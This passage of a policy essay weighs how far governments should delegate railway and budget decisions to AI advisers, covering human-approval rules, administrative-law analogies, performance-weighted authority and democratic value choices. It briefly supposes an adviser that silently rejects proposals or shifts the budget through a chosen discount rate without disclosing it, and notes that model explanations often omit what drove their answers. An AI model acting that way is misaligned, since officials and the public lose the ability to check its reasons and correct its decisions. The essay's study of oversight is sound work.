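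The memo covers only hiring, but the same test would be useful for railways. By approving the top 20 of 60 projects, the minister accepts that each of the 20 is a better choice than each of the other 40, a total of 800 comparisons. Officials will not check them all. They could concentrate on the projects ranked 15th to 25th, where a small error could change which are approved, but they would miss an excellent project that the model wrongly ranked 50th.

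OPM's test also depends on good records. It treats an AI system as high-impact if an official's stated reasons only repeat the system's and the official has not checked them independently. But an official can ask the system to reword its reasons so that they look independent, and an auditor who sees only the file may not notice.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks such approval rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and made roughly this argument:

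1. The policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people are bad at this.
3. The requirement therefore gives a false sense of security, while letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the algorithm's errors.
4. It can also make a flawed algorithm seem legitimate without correcting it.

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that any human oversight they rely on works. The justification would then need public review and democratic approval. For example, the transport ministry would have to show that its model ranks finished projects better than a simple formula does and that its reviewers catch errors planted in the ranking.

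One reply is that much of the evidence in the second step comes from quick decisions about individuals, whereas officials can spend months on a railway. Reviewers who miss many errors can also be worth having if the ones they catch are expensive. These points weaken Green's argument when applied to large investments, but a ministry still needs to find out how good its own reviewers are.

A human approver also gives parliament someone to question. Green's argument is compatible with keeping an approver for accountability, as long as the ministry doesn't treat the approver as evidence that the advice is safe.

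The institutions that review the justification can fail too, and this objection is harder to answer. They may know less about the model than the ministry does, and a committee that receives a 200-page justification could approve it as automatically as a minister approves a ranking. They could also delay a useful tool, and if the ministry's current forecasts are poor, a year's wait means another year of poor decisions. OMB's exemption for pilots, which must be limited in scale and duration, is a sensible compromise. The ministry could run the model alongside its normal process for a year and use the results in its justification.

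Green is right about any rule that relies on approval alone. Requiring a justification in advance may be too much work for a tool that sorts office supplies, but the work is small relative to the stakes when a tool helps to allocate billions of pounds.

### Lessons from administrative law

Other writers assume that someone has tested the AI and ask how much power it should have. Caputo draws lessons from administrative law, which governs how legislatures delegate power to expert agencies.

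The first lesson is to state a clear governing principle. American law requires Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. "Recommend the best railways" would be a poor principle for an AI adviser because it leaves open what "best" means. "Rank the projects by net present social value, using the Treasury's discount rate and income weights" is much clearer, and officials can check whether the adviser followed it. They can also see what the adviser has left out, such as national security.

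Another option is to limit what anyone may delegate. American courts expect Congress to be especially explicit when it lets an agency decide a question of major importance. A government could likewise forbid AI systems from deciding certain questions, or require a specific vote in parliament first. It would have to choose which decisions these limits cover. A limit of £1bn per project would do little to restrict an adviser that could approve 30 projects worth £900m each.

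Courts also require agencies to give reasons and to consider the whole record of evidence. Judges can check this even when they can't tell whether the agency reached the right answer. The agency must give its real reasons, not justifications it invented afterwards. Caputo hopes that new techniques for studying AI systems, including monitoring their written reasoning, could eventually reveal more about an AI's reasons than we can learn about a human agency's. This is currently the weakest part of the comparison, because models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. Officials can still require a complete record of the adviser's inputs, instructions and outputs.

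Agencies must usually let the public comment before they make rules. People who live near a proposed line may know that a field floods every spring or that a footpath is the only safe way to the school. An AI adviser could read ten thousand comments and answer each one, which few ministries have the staff to do. But people may reasonably want to know that somebody with the power to change the decision has considered their objections.

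Caputo calls this analysis preliminary and developed it for the use of AI in governing AI, but one of his examples resembles a public budget. He thinks an AI company might let an AI system allocate the company's limited staff time for safety testing, provided the system explains its allocation and a person approves very large shifts. A ministry could similarly let an AI adviser reorder small station repairs within a region but require an official's approval before the adviser moved more than 10% of the money to another region.

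In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that agencies can use machine learning without breaking the usual rules on delegation, fair procedure and discrimination. Someone has to give a machine-learning system a precise mathematical goal, which can make its governing principle clearer than the one a human official follows.

That argument works well for a statistical model that predicts railway costs and is trained to minimise its average error. It is less convincing for a language model. Its developer trained it for many purposes, and the ministry adds instructions in ordinary words, so no formula defines its objective when it ranks one railway above another. The argument also shows only that using AI can be legal, and a ministry could lawfully delegate a decision to a model that makes it badly.

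### Authority that depends on performance

Instead of deciding once how much to delegate, a government could give an AI adviser more influence as its record improves and less as it worsens. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, sets out a mathematical version. The organisation combines the AI's figure with a reference figure from a method that it has already validated:

Figure used = *α* × AI's figure + (1 − *α*) × reference figure

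The weight *α* is 0 if the organisation ignores the AI and 1 if it fully adopts the AI's figure. The weight depends on evidence about the AI's reliability and on how much harm a mistake could do. Dixon argues that it should not depend mainly on how confident the AI claims to be.

Suppose the AI adviser expects the station programme to cost £1,000m, while a reference class of similar buildings suggests £1,360m. If the benefits are worth £1,287m, the programme breaks even when *α*, the weight given to the adviser's estimate, is about 0.2. At any higher weight the stations seem worth building, so whoever sets the weight may be deciding whether to build them.

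The ministry can avoid choosing the weight to suit the answer by fixing a formula in advance. If both forecasts are right on average and their errors are unrelated, a standard result in statistics gives the most accurate combination:

*α* = (reference error)² ÷ [(AI error)² + (reference error)²]

If the reference forecast typically misses by 30% and the AI by 20%, *α* is 0.69, the combined cost is £1,111m and the stations have a net value of £176m. If the AI typically misses by 60%, *α* drops to 0.2 and the stations roughly break even. The ministry should therefore build them only if the AI's typical error is less than about twice the reference forecast's.

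Dixon's own method is more elaborate, because it also plans for how the evidence may change. In simulations, it did better than five simpler policies when the AI was good, improving or fragile. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled the AI's advice back towards the reference did best. But Dixon scored the policies partly by a measure he designed to reflect his method's aims. The other tests used past data from financial markets, where results arrive quickly.

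A rail ministry would have to wait much longer. If it starts five large projects a year and each takes nine years, it needs about 12 years to collect 20 results. The vendor will have replaced the model by then, and the old version's record may not justify giving the new one the same authority. The ministry could learn sooner from smaller works, or by comparing the adviser's cost estimates with contractors' bids, though bids can also turn out too low.

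Performance-based authority works better for cost estimates, which a ministry can average, than for choices between distinct options, such as whether to build a railway through the valley or over the hill. For such choices, the ministry could vary the adviser's power in steps, from commenting on options to recommending one, and then to making small decisions unless an official objects. Authority should also be easier to lose than to gain, because the loss from one very bad investment can exceed the gains from several good ones.

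### Who should choose who gains and who loses?

The democratic objection to delegation would remain even if an AI adviser predicted every effect of a railway correctly, because someone would still have to decide whose gains matter more. That is a political question, and citizens can vote out a minister who answers it badly.

Suppose the ministry can afford a northern line or a southern one, but not both. The northern line would bring benefits of £1,300m to commuters whose median income is 20% above the national median. The southern line would bring £1,150m to towns where the median income is 20% below the national median. Without income weights, the northern line wins. With the Treasury's income weights, which use a power of 1.3, the northern benefits count as £1,026m and the southern ones as £1,537m.

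The southern line ranks higher at any power above about 0.3. Research into how much an extra pound matters to rich and poor people can help in choosing the power, but it can't show how much the government should care about equality. If the ministry asked a language model which line was better, the model would have to choose the power without authorisation.

A defender of delegation could answer that democracies already let experts make such judgements. Economists recommended their government's discount rate, for example, and few voters could name it. An elected government could likewise choose the weights openly and then let the AI adviser apply them. This is a good answer when the government has thought about what the weights imply. But people often discover what they value by looking at particular cases. A minister might support a weight in principle and reconsider on learning that applying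 it would close the only railway to a remote town.

The minister should therefore be able to depart from the ranking, but this makes favouritism possible again. A reasonable compromise is to let the minister overrule the ranking, provided the minister publishes the reasons. Voters could then see how the agreed weights ranked the options and why the minister chose differently.

### The case for delegating more

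Anyone who objects that an AI adviser might be biased should compare it with the people it would replace, who are not neutral, well-informed officials. Project promoters understate costs, ministers announce railways before anyone has appraised them, and governments rarely drop a project once it is in the plan.

Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges. Algorithms are also often easier to correct than judges, because an engineer who finds a bias in an algorithm can change it for every future case. In theory, a well-informed adviser with only a small bias can make better decisions alone than an official who relies on its advice.

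The bail research supports using AI in public decisions, but its findings don't transfer easily to railways. Courts handle many similar cases and soon learn whether a released defendant fails to appear. A ministry that delegated decisions on 20 railways to a biased model might build most of them before discovering the bias.

Political influence on investment decisions is sometimes legitimate. A party that won an election after promising to invest in poorer regions has good reason to put them first, but a minister shouldn't move a station into a marginal constituency just to win votes. A system that ignored politics altogether would prevent both kinds of influence.

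Delegation could also move favouritism somewhere less visible. If an AI ranking decided which railways to build, promoters would stop lobbying the minister about individual lines and instead lobby the officials who choose the data, weights and instructions. That could still be an improvement, provided the public can see the weights, because a change in the weights affects every project and is harder to tailor to a single railway.

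### Four decisions

These arguments lead to different answers for different decisions, even when the same AI adviser is involved in all of them.

| Decision | Is there an answer to test against? | What the adviser could do | What people should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a cost | Yes, the final cost | Supply the main estimate | Control of the tests and an independent estimate |
| Screening a portfolio | Partly | Choose which proposals get a full appraisal | The criteria and checks on rejected proposals |
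| Choosing a route | Only for its measurable effects | Suggest routes and compare their effects | The choice, after hearing from those affected |
| Setting the national infrastructure budget | No | Show what different budgets would buy | The total and how to divide it |

Estimating a cost is the easiest decision to delegate. "Predict the average final cost in today's prices" is a clear instruction, and the ministry can measure the error once the project is finished. The democratic objection has little force here, since what a project will cost is a question of fact that voters don't decide. The ministry should still keep a reference class forecast, to measure the adviser against and to use if the adviser fails.

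Screening a portfolio is riskier because officials don't see the rejected proposals. OMB's description of AI risk includes this kind of case, where a system "silently declines to take an action". Suppose the ministry originally received 200 rail proposals, and the AI adviser rejected 140 before any official read them. Officials could check its rejections by fully appraising 14 of the 140, chosen at random. If the adviser had rejected 14 good proposals, the sample would have a 79% chance of including at least one of them. If three of the sampled proposals were good, the adviser probably rejected about 30 good ones in total.

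With that safeguard, supporters of performance-based authority could let the adviser screen more proposals as its error rate fell. Someone who takes the democratic objection seriously would also want to know whether most of the rejected proposals came from one region, since small towns may submit worse documents for equally good projects.

The positions differ most over the choice of a route. A supporter of more delegation might want the AI to choose, because politicians can easily use a route to do someone a favour. But moving a line by a kilometre can spare one village and divide another, and no forecast can settle which village should bear the loss. An AI adviser can still help. It might find a third route that harms neither village, or show that the minister's preferred route costs £80m more than the alternative. In that second case, the minister should have to justify the extra cost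 publicly.

The national infrastructure budget is a poor candidate for delegation, even to an excellent adviser. No agreed goal covers railways, flood defences and lower taxes, so an adviser told to maximise public benefit would have to decide what counts as a benefit. Even a technical-looking assumption, such as the discount rate, can move money between generations. Cutting the rate from 3.5% to 3% raises the present value of a benefit in year 10 by 5%, but in year 60 by 34%. An adviser that could choose the rate could therefore shift the budget towards long-lived assets such as sea walls without disclosing that this favours future generations.

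Some democracies delegate important economic decisions, for example by letting central banks set interest rates. Those banks usually have a published inflation target, and the public can see within a few years whether they met it. A government could give an AI adviser a narrower task with a similar target, such as keeping existing bridges at an agreed level of safety for the least money. Deciding how many new bridges to build, and who should pay for them, has no equivalent target.

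### Common ground

Supporters of these positions could agree on several conditions. People should set the goal, and even Coglianese and Lehr, who argue for the legality of machine learning, assume that someone has specified what the system should aim for. The ministry should test the adviser on the particular job before relying on it. The power should be explicit and easy to withdraw, because nobody can review a delegation that grew out of habit. Most of the disagreement is about the middle two decisions, where forecasts and value judgements are hard to separate.

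A ministry could put the shared conditions into a short written mandate. For a cost adviser, the mandate might allow a named version of the model to supply the main estimate for rail projects below £200m. Analysts would have to explain any estimate more than 20% away from the reference class. The permission would expire after a year, or as soon as the vendor changed the model, and the ministry would publish the adviser's errors as projects finished. The EU's high-risk rules and Canada's directive probably wouldn't require such a mandate, but a ministry can adopt one without a change in the law.
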